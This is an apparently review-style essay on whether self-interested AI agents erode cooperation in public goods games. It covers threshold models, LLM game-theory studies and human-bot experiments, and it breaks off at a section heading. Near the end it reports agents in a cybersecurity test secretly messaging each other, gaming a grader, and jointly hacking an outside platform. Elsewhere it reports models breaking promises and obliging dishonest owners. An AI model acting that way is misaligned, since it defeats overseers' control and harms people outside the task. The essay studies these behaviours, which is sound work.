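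The basic public goods game favours the selfish minority. Conditional cooperators who see others withhold have a reason to withhold too, while a player who cares only about money gains nothing in that round by copying a generous groupmate. Changing the rules to allow punishment can reverse this. A player earns 12 tokens more by keeping all 20 than by giving them, so purely selfish players would contribute if even one groupmate could be relied on to take 15 tokens from anyone who gave nothing. A far-sighted agent among perfect matchers also gains by contributing, but its incentive is the others' future contributions.

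This argument applies to members who respond to incentives. A bot that always gives zero would keep doing so even though it would lose the 15 tokens every round. People cannot change a fixed free-rider's behaviour, although it can still influence theirs, so a cooperative minority loses its usual means of getting selfish members to cooperate. Whether the same is true of an LLM agent depends on how it reacts to losing money, which nobody can infer from the fact that it is an AI.

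### Tipping points

The arithmetic has no threshold. Each additional free-rider makes contributions fall a little faster or a little further, and among perfect matchers a single one eventually brings them to zero. Research on social conventions has instead found tipping points, where a determined minority achieves almost nothing until it reaches a certain size and then changes everyone's behaviour.

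The best-known experiment is reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

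In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members, an average of 6 percent of the other people were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others switched. The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group, and in one pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

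Centola and his co-authors explain the threshold with a model in which people use whichever name would have earned them the most in about their last 9 to 13 encounters. Someone who meets several confederates in a short time will switch to the new name and pass it on to others. If there are few confederates, these converts soon meet enough users of the old name to switch back. Above the threshold, people convert faster than earlier converts switch back. The threshold rises if people remember more encounters, and Centola and his co-authors stress that they do not expect 25 percent to hold everywhere.

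The experiment gives no reason to expect cooperation to collapse when one member of a group of four is an agent, even though that agent makes up 25 percent of the group. The experiment tested a convention in which two names were equally good and people were paid to match each other, so switching became profitable once enough people used the new name. Contributing to a common pot costs the contributor money whatever the others do, so free-riding is profitable however few people do it, and in a single round no number of committed contributors can make giving profitable.

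Costly cooperation can also have a tipping point if people's willingness to give changes abruptly. Suppose each of four people contributes everything if at least two of the other three do, and otherwise nothing. If an agent that never gives replaces one person, the remaining three still see two other contributors each and keep giving. If a second agent replaces another person, the remaining two see only one other contributor each and stop. The average schedule from Zurich shows no such abrupt change, and the gradual decline in the bad-apple study also suggests there isn't one. But a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individuals' giving, so in a particular group the second free-rider could matter far more than the first.

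Thresholds also vary among artificial agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 LLM agents play a similar naming game, with letters as names and a memory of five encounters. They used three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now far behind current models. The agents agreed on a common name without central instruction, and a large enough committed minority could overturn it. The size needed depended on the model and the name. With only two names available, the agents showed no preference in their first encounter but came to favour one as they built up a memory of earlier rounds. A minority needed fewer members to promote the favoured name than to replace it.

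Even identical agents playing an identical game had different thresholds for different letters, which is another reason not to apply a percentage from one setting to another. Ashery and colleagues list estimates from earlier work ranging from 0.3 percent for some changes in language and social behaviour to 40 percent for gender conventions in corporate leadership. Their experiment included no people and no costly contributions, so we can't use it to estimate how many selfish agents a human group can tolerate.

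### Defecting agents in larger populations

Mathematical models of whole populations cover costly cooperation, though they replace real people with simple rules. In *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023) add agents to a large human population. The humans meet at random, play a two-person game once, and gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more. The agents cooperate with a fixed probability, which can be zero. The effect of defecting agents depends on the game.

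In a prisoner's dilemma, a few fixed free-riders make no difference to the final outcome, because defection always has the higher payoff and everyone in the model ends up defecting with or without them. The linear public goods game has the same structure. The result resembles an extreme form of the measured schedule, since an agent can do little harm to cooperation that was going to disappear anyway.

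In a stag hunt, a player does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. In one example, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 0.6 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.2 for cooperating against a defector. Cooperation then takes over if more than a third of the people cooperate at the start. With one defecting agent for every three people, that threshold rises to 44 percent of the people. With two or more defecting agents per person, cooperation always collapses. A few agents can therefore change the outcome, but only if the share of people cooperating at the start is already close to the threshold.

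Surprisingly, adding defecting agents can make people cooperate more in the snowdrift game, which is named after two drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. Each prefers that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The firms with the shared software library would be in this position if a serious security hole appeared that any one of them could fix. A firm that knows the others won't act has more reason to fix it. With a payoff of 0.5 for the lone shoveller and 1.2 for the driver who watches, about 71 percent of people cooperate when there are no agents, and all of them do when two defecting agents join for every five people.

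Guo and colleagues describe this as defecting agents promoting human cooperation. People do cooperate more often, which would look like a success in a study that measured only cooperation, but they are no better off. With five cooperating people and two defecting agents, 71 percent of the population cooperates, the same as before, because the people make up for the agents' defection. The people's average payoff stays at 0.86 per encounter. If there are as many agents as people, it falls to 0.75, because all the people are already cooperating and can't compensate for more defectors.

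These results come from theory and simulation. The people in the model copy strategies that earn more, and they don't resent a partner who leaves them to do the work. The results also change when this copying is less reliable. If people only weakly favour the strategy that earns more, and can also imitate the agents, cooperative agents raise cooperation in all three games, including the snowdrift game.

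The more recent *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models how many agents a network should contain. Agents are placed at random among people who play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and tend to copy the neighbours who do well. Some agents are neutral and don't affect anyone's payoff. Others follow a version of tit for tat, rewarding neighbours who cooperate and withholding the reward from those who defect.

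Cooperation was highest when agents filled an intermediate share of the network, between 40 and 50 percent in the main example, where each member had four neighbours. Neutral agents help by separating people, much as empty seats would, which protects cooperators from neighbours who exploit them. When there are too many agents, cooperators can no longer form clusters or win over the defectors next to them. In the example, Fu and colleagues' formula puts the long-run share of cooperators at about 42 percent without agents, with a peak of about 56 percent with neutral agents and 78 percent with tit-for-tat agents. Neutral agents must fill a sixth of the network to raise that share above half, while 5 percent is enough for tit-for-tat agents.

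Neither kind of agent is selfish, so the best share in this model is not evidence for adding free-riders. But the formula also covers an agent that always defects, so a neighbour who helps it gets nothing back. Such an agent still separates people, as a neutral one does. In the version of the game that Fu and his co-authors use, a cooperator gives up some payoff to give a neighbour a larger benefit, and the losses that defecting agents cause cooperators exactly cancel the advantage of separating people. In that game, if cooperation is below one half without agents, no number of defecting agents can raise it above one half.

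## How self-interested current AI agents are

The calculations so far are for an agent that gives nothing, no matter what the others do. Some LLM agents have played almost exactly like that, but others cooperate more than people usually do, and many adjust to their partners. Most of the evidence comes from games without people, in which a model plays with copies of itself, other models or scripted partners.

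### Reasoning models in 2025

Much of the worry that AI agents will be selfish comes from two 2025 studies of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a one-round public goods game with four players. Each player started with 100 points and had to put either all or none of them in the pot. The pot doubled, for a marginal per capita return of 0.5. The prompt did not tell the model what to aim for.

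OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length by default, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it write out a series of steps first, it contributed less often, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33 percent of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by more than half. The model was the same throughout, so the extra steps must have caused the declines, but they may have done more than improve its reasoning. In one trial, the last of the five steps that GPT-4o set itself was to "ensure self-interest", which the prompt had not mentioned. Asking a model to reconsider may also imply that its first answer was wrong.

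Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers, some with built-in reasoning and some without. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Model | Reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 95 | 96 |
| o1 | Yes | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3 | 23 |
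| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | Yes | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but reasoning alone can't explain these numbers. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. In the cleanest comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour hardly changed when the researchers switched on its thinking mode. OpenAI's two models came out seven months apart and may differ in many other ways.

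o1 was also less willing to enforce cooperation. In one game, the model learned that a player had taken points from someone else, and it could pay 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o paid in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. This did not hold for every developer, however, since DeepSeek's reasoning model punished the taker slightly more often than its counterpart.

Ten-round games with mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 come closer to testing how a selfish member affects a group. In groups with two of each, 57.5 percent of players cooperated at first, and cooperation then settled below 50 percent. GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on, as a human conditional cooperator might, but o1 cooperated more, so it was not a fixed free-rider. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, yet groups with more o1 players earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average,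 and all-o1 groups gained 740. These figures appear to be how much more the whole group earned than if every player had kept everything, and the maximum possible gain was 4,000.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* gave agents a way to enforce contributions and let them decide whether to use it. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent chose between two groups. In both, agents could give up to 20 tokens to a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6. One group, called the sanctioning institution, also gave each member 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members after seeing their contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

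Meta's Llama 3.3 70B almost always chose the sanctioning institution and gave an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, or 94 percent. People had given 18.3 in the experiment the researchers based theirs on. The three other models without built-in reasoning gave between 69 and 74 percent. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini gave 27 percent, o1-preview gave 46 percent, and o3-mini gave 46, 55 and 63 percent at its low, medium and high reasoning settings.

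o3-mini contributed more at each higher reasoning setting, which fits poorly with the idea that more reasoning makes a model more selfish, although the researchers ran the high setting only once. Not all the reasoning models free-rode. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions, but o3-mini at the medium setting never gave so little and mostly contributed about half its tokens, whatever happened.

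Each agent also had to justify its decisions in writing. In one round without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, because nothing in that round encouraged others to cooperate. Llama wrote that a full contribution would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", and might lead others to reward it. Llama's argument is partly wrong. With all seven agents in one group, a token in the pot returns only 0.23 tokens to the giver, so contributing could raise Llama's payoff only if others responded with rewards or higher contributions. Some of Llama's apparent generosity may therefore come from misunderstanding the payoffs, which is also one explanation for early giving among people. But written justifications don't necessarily reveal what produced a choice.

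### Differences between models in 2026

Tests of newer models show no general trend toward selfishness. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play the game once.

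Newer models from the same developer could be more or less cooperative than older ones. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. Size also mattered, as the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. A company that upgrades its agent's model could therefore unintentionally change how the agent behaves in a shared project.

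The gap between the extremes partly reflects the study's design. Sixteen mostly smaller models played against each other and against scripted strategies. The nine larger models played only against scripted strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy. A model that reciprocates cooperation will score higher if it meets more cooperative partners, so the two sets of averages are not strictly comparable.

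Affonso also measured how each model responded to its partner's last move, which is less sensitive to this problem. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.1 percent of rounds after its partner cooperated and 1.0 percent after its partner defected, which is very close to always defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 percent of rounds after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner defected, so it would stop helping a free-rider almost at once.

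Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94 percent of its tokens in the sanctioning game. In the other experiment, it cooperated in only 14.3 percent of rounds after its partner had cooperated, and in 22.2 percent after its partner had defected. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in many ways, including whether players could earn rewards. But a high score in one game is a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in another.

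Models from different providers differed much less in an experiment that gave newer models the same partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. Each model's overall cooperation rate was between 52 and 57 percent. A generous partner reliably returned cooperation and was lenient toward defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the model, while taking a larger share for itself. The models cooperated in 91.2 percent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 percent with extortionate ones.

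These models also seemed to understand the payoffs. In a version of the game where cooperating was always best for both the model and its partner, all three cooperated every time. Models from the previous generation had done so only about 60 percent of the time.

The last round helps distinguish a reciprocal player from one that cooperates only while it pays. A far-sighted selfish agent among perfect matchers would contribute until shortly before the end and then stop. GPT 5.2 played much like this in de Melo and colleagues' experiment, where it always defected against generous partners in round 20. Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated with them. Gemini 3 also cooperated to the end if the partner had a good reputation. But in Affonso's ten-round games, which did not tell players about reputations, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine and never in round ten. A group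 that worked with such an agent on one short project might not notice a problem until the final contribution was due.

Agents that can communicate have another way to exploit a group: they can promise to contribute and then withhold. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-round games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios.

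Some broken promises help everyone, so the overall rate of broken promises does not measure free-riding. For example, if all players have announced that they won't volunteer to prevent a shared loss, a player who volunteers after all benefits the whole group. Where a model could gain by breaking its promise at the group's expense, it did so 38.4 percent of the time. This figure has two limitations. The researchers assigned the promises, so the models were not breaking commitments they had chosen to make. The researchers also instructed the models to maximise their own payout, and in the public goods game, following that instruction exactly would have meant breaking every promise to contribute.

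### Why responsiveness matters

Two agents with similar average contributions can affect a group differently. Suppose three people have each been giving 8 tokens, and each exactly matches the average of what the others gave in the last round. An agent then joins them. If the agent gives 4 tokens in every round, the people eventually come down to 4 as well. If it gives 4 in its first round and then matches the others, the group settles at 7. If the other three were free-riders instead, the agent that always gives 4 would keep doing so, while the matching agent would give nothing after the first round. Researchers can't tell these agents apart from a single average measured with one kind of partner.

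Claude Opus 4.6 resembles the matching agent, though not perfectly. If pairs of players started by cooperating and then followed the response rates that Affonso measured for it, about 59 percent of players would still be cooperating in round ten. Cooperation would decline because players occasionally fail to return it and rarely forgive each other when that happens. This is a version of the imperfect conditional cooperation that lowers contributions among people. The calculation assumes that the rates, which come from games against scripted players, also apply when two such players face each other.

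Models can also cooperate out of something like habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a collective-risk game in which six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group gives 120 units in total, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a chance, stated in advance, that a disaster wipes out what everyone has left. Each player's fair share is 2 units per round, which leaves them with 20. When the chance of disaster is only 10 percent, the group would do better to give nothing, because each player would then keep 36 units on average.

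The researchers tested one model each from five developers: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. In groups of copies of one model, all but Grok gave roughly the fair share whenever there was any risk, and almost the same amount at low risk as at high risk. Grok gave much more than its share. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups responded strongly to the risk, reaching the target in half of their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

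The clearest sign that the models gave out of habit came when there was no risk. Contributions then benefited nobody, but every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still gave between 18 and 37 of its 40 units. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave exactly what the group needed when the risk was high, but it did the same when there was no risk.

The models responded to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted players who gave a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 percent. Some responses were not sensible. Qwen gave more when its partners gave nothing, and Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the group could no longer reach the target.

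An agent can have a high average contribution and still make its group miss the target. In groups of its own copies, Qwen usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Holding back those 2 units could cause a group that had collected 118 to fail. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached it.

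Such a lapse also hurts the agent, so it isn't selfish. If the agent's last 2 units would secure the target, contributing them leaves it with a certain 20. Withholding them leaves it with 22, but at 90 percent risk it has only a 10 percent chance of keeping them, so they are worth 2.2 on average. Even at 10 percent risk, they are worth 19.8, slightly less than 20. Qwen stopped just as often when the group needed its contribution as when it didn't. This would look like free-riding to the other members, but threatening punishment may do little to correct it if the agent already ignores its own losses.

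An AI model can closely match average human behaviour and still respond differently from people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used AI models to repeat an earlier human experiment in which each player faced a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours in a network. Of nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human results. On a grid where each player had four neighbours, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, averaging 29 percent compared with 37 percent in the human experiment.

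But individual cooperation rates varied far more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, than among agents, with 7. After defecting in a round, the agents on the grid also responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people. Replacing a person with such an agent might barely change a group's average cooperation at first but still alter what happens once someone starts to free-ride.

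### Prompts, payoffs and owners

An agent's default behaviour matters less if a sentence in its instructions can change it. Huynh and colleagues reworded their game in neutral terms, dropping the climate theme and the statement that the group "must" reach its target. This had little effect on most models. They then added a sentence saying that the player cared only about its own final cash payoff. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok's fell only from 39.8 to 36.7.

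At zero risk, giving helped nobody, so models that stopped giving were not free-riding. At 10 and 90 percent risk, Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units with the selfish goal. GPT-5.6 Luna became more strategic, giving 7.7 units at 10 percent risk and 20.1 at 90 percent. Only Qwen cut its contributions substantially at both levels, and its groups never reached the target. The experiment tested only one wording of the goal, in groups made up of copies of the same model, so the same instruction might do more damage in a group that included people.

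In preliminary trials, Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more points to contribute, so they kept the amount small in their repeated games. How often the groups in those games cooperated therefore depends partly on the amount Li and Shirado chose.

None of these games gave the agent an owner with real money at stake. An owner could also ask an agent to act dishonestly. Affonso cites research in which LLM agents went along with dishonest requests in 79 to 98 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for people acting on someone else's behalf. A cooperative default may therefore do little to stop an owner who wants to free-ride. In the opening example, an instruction to keep costs down would be enough to make the software firm's agent take every fix and submit none, even if the agent had no selfish tendency of its own. Developers can also give an agent a fair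 or selfish persona, which researchers have tried with human partners.

Owners also influence behaviour through their choice of agent. In the collective-risk game, the member who gives least always has the highest expected payoff in the group, even if giving so little causes everyone to fail. Huynh and colleagues simulated users who imitate whichever agents earn more. In a population of only six agents, all playing together, this imitation favoured Qwen. At 90 percent risk, groups then reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when users picked models at random.

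When a population of 30 formed random groups of six, imitation instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 50 and 90 percent risk. An agent that makes its own groups fail still earns more than its groupmates, but it may earn less than agents in groups that succeed. A firm that compared its agent only with the other members of one project would be more likely to end up with a free-rider.

### From games to real tasks

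An agent's contributions in a game are useful evidence only if they are related to how it behaves in actual work. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this link with 41 open-weight models. Each model played six economic games and then worked in teams of agents that analysed data and wrote a scientific report. The agents shared a budget, so one that used too much could leave others unable to finish.

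In one game that closely resembled this situation, players could take resources from a shared pool to improve their own group's work, but every group had to succeed for anyone to earn a reward. Models that took more in this game wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports. The researchers conclude that games can help screen models before a more expensive test.

The public goods game was a much less straightforward predictor. Models that gave more to their group's pot wrote reports that scored higher for quality but lower for accuracy and completeness. Contributions one standard deviation higher went with completeness scores 0.27 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for model size and several measures of ability. These are associations between models, and some other difference in training could explain them. The report scores also measured how well a team performed,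 not whether any member exploited the rest. Still, the results give little reason to treat a high contribution in a public goods game as a reliable sign that a model is cooperative in general.

The same experiment weakens the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. Models with built-in reasoning did not play more selfishly on average, and asking models to reason step by step had no effect. Asking them to consider what other players were thinking moved their play somewhat closer to what was best for everyone but did not make their reports more accurate.

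In the summer of 2026, AI agents made sacrifices for each other outside any economic game. OpenAI was running about 1,200 copies of its agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposed to work alone. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another and jointly hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how the agents had worked together. According to the full report, as quoted in *Sacrifice Rational* (Henry, 2026), agents mostly shared information "with no clear benefit for their own task".

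Some agents also gave up their own runs to help others. The agents were trying to learn how the automated grader worked, but submitting an answer ended an agent's run. According to Henry's account, one agent asked another that still had budget left to submit a deliberately wrong answer, so that the others could learn from the result. The second agent delayed for two hours, wrote that the information would be valuable to many, and then submitted the wrong answer. A coordinating agent had also assigned recruiters to persuade agents near the end of their budgets to make similar sacrifices.

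A payoff-maximising free-rider would not have done this, but the agent's motive is hard to tell. It had noted that an earlier mistake made its own run less valuable, so it had less to lose. In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reported three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training agents to be agreeable may make them easy to persuade, they may have absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success. The recruiters' pressure fits the first hypothesis, but these cases alone can't rule out the others.

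The sacrifices also helped other agents at the expense of people outside the group. An agent can therefore be unselfish toward some partners while seriously harming others. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found a milder form of this partiality in a test of whether five models acted with consideration for other AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration overall, and showed more when it had to give up less to help. Both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than those from other families. In a mixed group, agents from one family might therefore help each other without contributing to what they share with people.

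## Experiments with a bot inside a human group

To measure how people respond to a selfish agent, researchers have to put an artificial player into a human group, because games between AI models involve no people. Mutzner and colleagues tested this directly with groups playing an ordinary public goods game, some of which included a bot that never gave anything. They detected no effect on people's contributions. Bots did change how people behaved in other experiments, and several differences in design could explain the different results.

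### A free-riding bot among three people

Each group of three people and one bot played ten rounds, with 100 tokens each per round and a return of 0.375. The researchers labelled the bot as either a human or an AI, and it followed one of three rules: always give everything, match the group, or never give. Participants did not know which rule it followed and got only aggregate feedback. The final sample was 236 people recruited online.

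Contributions fell similarly in all six conditions, from about 40–50 tokens at first to 30–40 by the end. People grouped with the always-giving bot tended to give the most, followed by those with the free-riding bot and then those with the matching bot. If people had responded strongly to what the bot gave, those with the free-riding bot should have given the least.

The label also made little difference. People often cooperate less with a labelled machine in two-person games, so Mutzner and colleagues had expected lower contributions in the AI-labelled groups. After adjusting for previous contributions, they estimated that people in those groups gave 0.4 tokens less, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The whole interval lies within 5 tokens of zero, the margin they had chosen for treating the labels as equivalent. Excluding the 44 people who said they had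 doubted the description of their group did not change the conclusion.

The researchers ran this equivalence test only for the label. For the free-riding bot, they simply detected no effect, which is weaker evidence than a test showing that any effect must be small.

### What the result can rule out

The experiment had 236 participants but fewer independent observations. The three people in each group saw the same totals and influenced each other, so their contributions are likely to be similar. There were only about 79 groups, or 13 in each of the six conditions. The statistical model allows for differences between individuals but not between groups, so it treats groupmates as if they had played separately.

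The finding about labels probably holds despite this problem. If groupmates' contributions were correlated at 0.3, the confidence interval would widen to about −4.7 to 3.9 tokens, still within the margin. At a correlation of 0.5, the interval would extend just beyond the margin. The margin also applies to the difference between people with the same previous contributions. Because people partly repeat what they gave before and respond to each other, a constant difference of 5 tokens between such people would grow into a gap of 8 or 9.

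The problem is more serious for the free-riding bot. Combining the two labels leaves about 26 groups for each type of bot. If group averages had a standard deviation of 15 tokens, comparing the two types would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 12 tokens. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 7 tokens, the researchers would need about 72 groups with each bot.

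Their main analysis also makes the bot's influence hard to detect. It predicts each person's contribution from the label, the bot's rule, and what the person and the others gave in the previous round. People gave 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had given on average, and 0.28 more for each extra token they themselves had given. With those amounts held fixed, people grouped with the free-riding bot gave 1.1 tokens more than people grouped with the always-giving bot (95 percent confidence interval -4.5 to 6.7).

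A free-riding bot lowers the total that the others in a group contribute. People saw only totals, so the bot could influence them only through those totals. If the analysis controls for others' contributions and includes the bot's, it compares people who saw equally generous groups, which removes the bot's only route of influence. The estimated effect of the bot's rule would then be close to zero even if the bot had clearly reduced contributions.

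Mutzner and colleagues don't say whether the measure includes the bot, but their estimates suggest that it does. If so, the estimates imply average contributions of roughly 48 tokens with the always-giving bot, 42 with the free-riding bot and 38 with the matching bot, the same order as in the raw averages. If the measure left the bot out, the estimates would put the free-riding bot's groups slightly above the always-giving bot's groups, which doesn't fit the raw averages. This evidence is indirect, and the gap of about 6 tokens between the free-riding and always-giving bots could be due to chance. Still, the analysis would hide a difference like this, and an experiment of this size could easily miss it.

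The raw averages don't control for anything, so they are a better guide to the bot's total effect. They are evidence against a large effect but don't rule out a smaller one. If people followed the average schedule from Zurich, scaled up to 100 tokens, those with an always-giving bot would eventually give about 20 tokens more than those with a free-riding bot. No difference close to that size appeared.

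The effect of replacing a person with an agent depends on how much the person would have given, and people don't usually give everything. The Zurich schedule predicts that adding a free-riding agent lowers the others' long-run contributions by less than 2 tokens in 100. Mutzner and colleagues could not have detected such a small change. They also had no all-human groups to compare with, since the fourth player was a bot even in groups labelled "human".

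### Why people reacted so little

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the bot's behaviour was diluted because it was only one of four members and people could not see its contribution separately. However, the bot had a large effect on the total. If each of the three people gives 40 tokens, the pot holds 120 with the free-riding bot and 220 with the always-giving one, and each person earns 105 and 142.5 tokens respectively. With the free-riding bot, cooperating earns each person only 5 tokens more than the 100 they would have if everyone kept everything.

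The players could not tell from the group's total what had caused it. A pot of 120 tokens might come from four people who each gave 30, which would not be unusual in a human group. Nobody played with more than one type of bot, so nobody could tell that the total would have been much higher with a different fourth player. Most people in the AI-labelled groups thought that the AI had contributed positively to the group's success, even though the bot never gave a token in about a third of those groups. The answers combine all three types of bot, so they don't show what people who played with the free-riding bot thought.

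People also followed others' contributions less closely than in Zurich. According to the estimates, if the others gave 10 tokens more in every round, a person would eventually give about 2 tokens more, compared with about 4 in the Zurich contribution tables. The methods differ, because the tables asked people to consider every possible average contribution, while the online players had to notice changes themselves. But people who respond weakly to their group will also respond weakly to a free-riding bot, however it is labelled.

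Low stakes could be part of the reason. Participants received £1 for every 1,500 tokens, so someone who kept 40 tokens instead of contributing them gained less than two pence. This explanation is uncertain, because Suri and Watts (2011) found in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* that halving the payment per point made little difference to contributions in another online public goods game.

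### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the norm

In the single prisoner's dilemma after the ten rounds, slightly more people cooperated than defected overall. About two-thirds of people cooperated after playing with a matching bot labelled as an AI, compared with roughly half in each of the human-labelled conditions. But Mutzner and colleagues found no systematic difference by label or by the bot's rule.

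This null result is also imprecise. With about 40 people per condition each making one choice, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 22 percentage points, even if groupmates' choices are independent. A free-riding bot could have lowered later cooperation from 55 to 40 percent without the researchers being able to detect it.

People who had given more, or whose groups had given more, were more likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that lowered a group's contributions might therefore also reduce cooperation later. But the link could exist only because cooperative people cooperate in both games.

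People gave somewhat less than they thought the norm required, but they strongly disapproved of giving nothing. On a four-point scale of social appropriateness, they rated contributing nothing at 1.3 on average, contributing 50 tokens at 3.21, and contributing either 75 or 100 at 3.45. Their median estimate of what others in their group had given was 40.8 tokens, very close to the actual 41.0, while their median estimate of what they were expected to give was 45.6.

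These answers hardly differed between the AI and human labels. However, Mutzner and colleagues report them only by label, not by what the bot did, so the answers can't show whether playing with a free-rider changed what people thought one ought to give. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they use the term "bounded" normative equivalence and caution that people might respond differently if they could see an AI's individual contributions.

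### When people can see who gives nothing

Suri and Watts used fixed free-riders in a game where people could see each contribution. They connected 24 players in a network where each had five neighbours. Players received 10 points in each of ten rounds, and each contributed point gave 0.4 points each to the contributor and all five neighbours. In some games, a computer controlled four of the players and either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. Nearly everyone else had exactly one of these bots as a neighbour. The researchers did not tell participants that some players might be computers.

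People gave less than in all-human games when the bots gave nothing, and more when the bots gave everything. Suri and Watts found this in all five types of network they tested. They compared 17 games with free-riding bots, 13 with always-giving bots and 23 without bots.

The free-riding bots had this effect even though each was only one of the five players a person faced, compared with one of three in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues. A small share of bots therefore can't explain why the later experiment detected no effect. Suri and Watts had more data and an all-human comparison, but their participants could also see that one particular neighbour gave nothing round after round.

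*The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* describes an experiment with 96 people in which information about one uncooperative member lowered cooperation, even when the group's overall contributions were controlled for. This happened both among people who mainly valued their own outcomes and among those who also valued other people's. Seeing one member give nothing gives people a reason to feel exploited, whereas they may take a low total to mean that the group is struggling. The uncooperative member was not presented as an AI, so the result supports visibility as an explanation for reduced cooperation but doesn't show how people would judge a machine.

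When Suri and Watts placed always-giving bots next to each other, people with two of them as neighbours gave less than people with one, though still more than people with none. The researchers think people may have been tempted to free-ride when others contributed a lot. The comparison combines separate series of games, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect of bots grows steadily with their number.

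### Three people and three bots with a shared target

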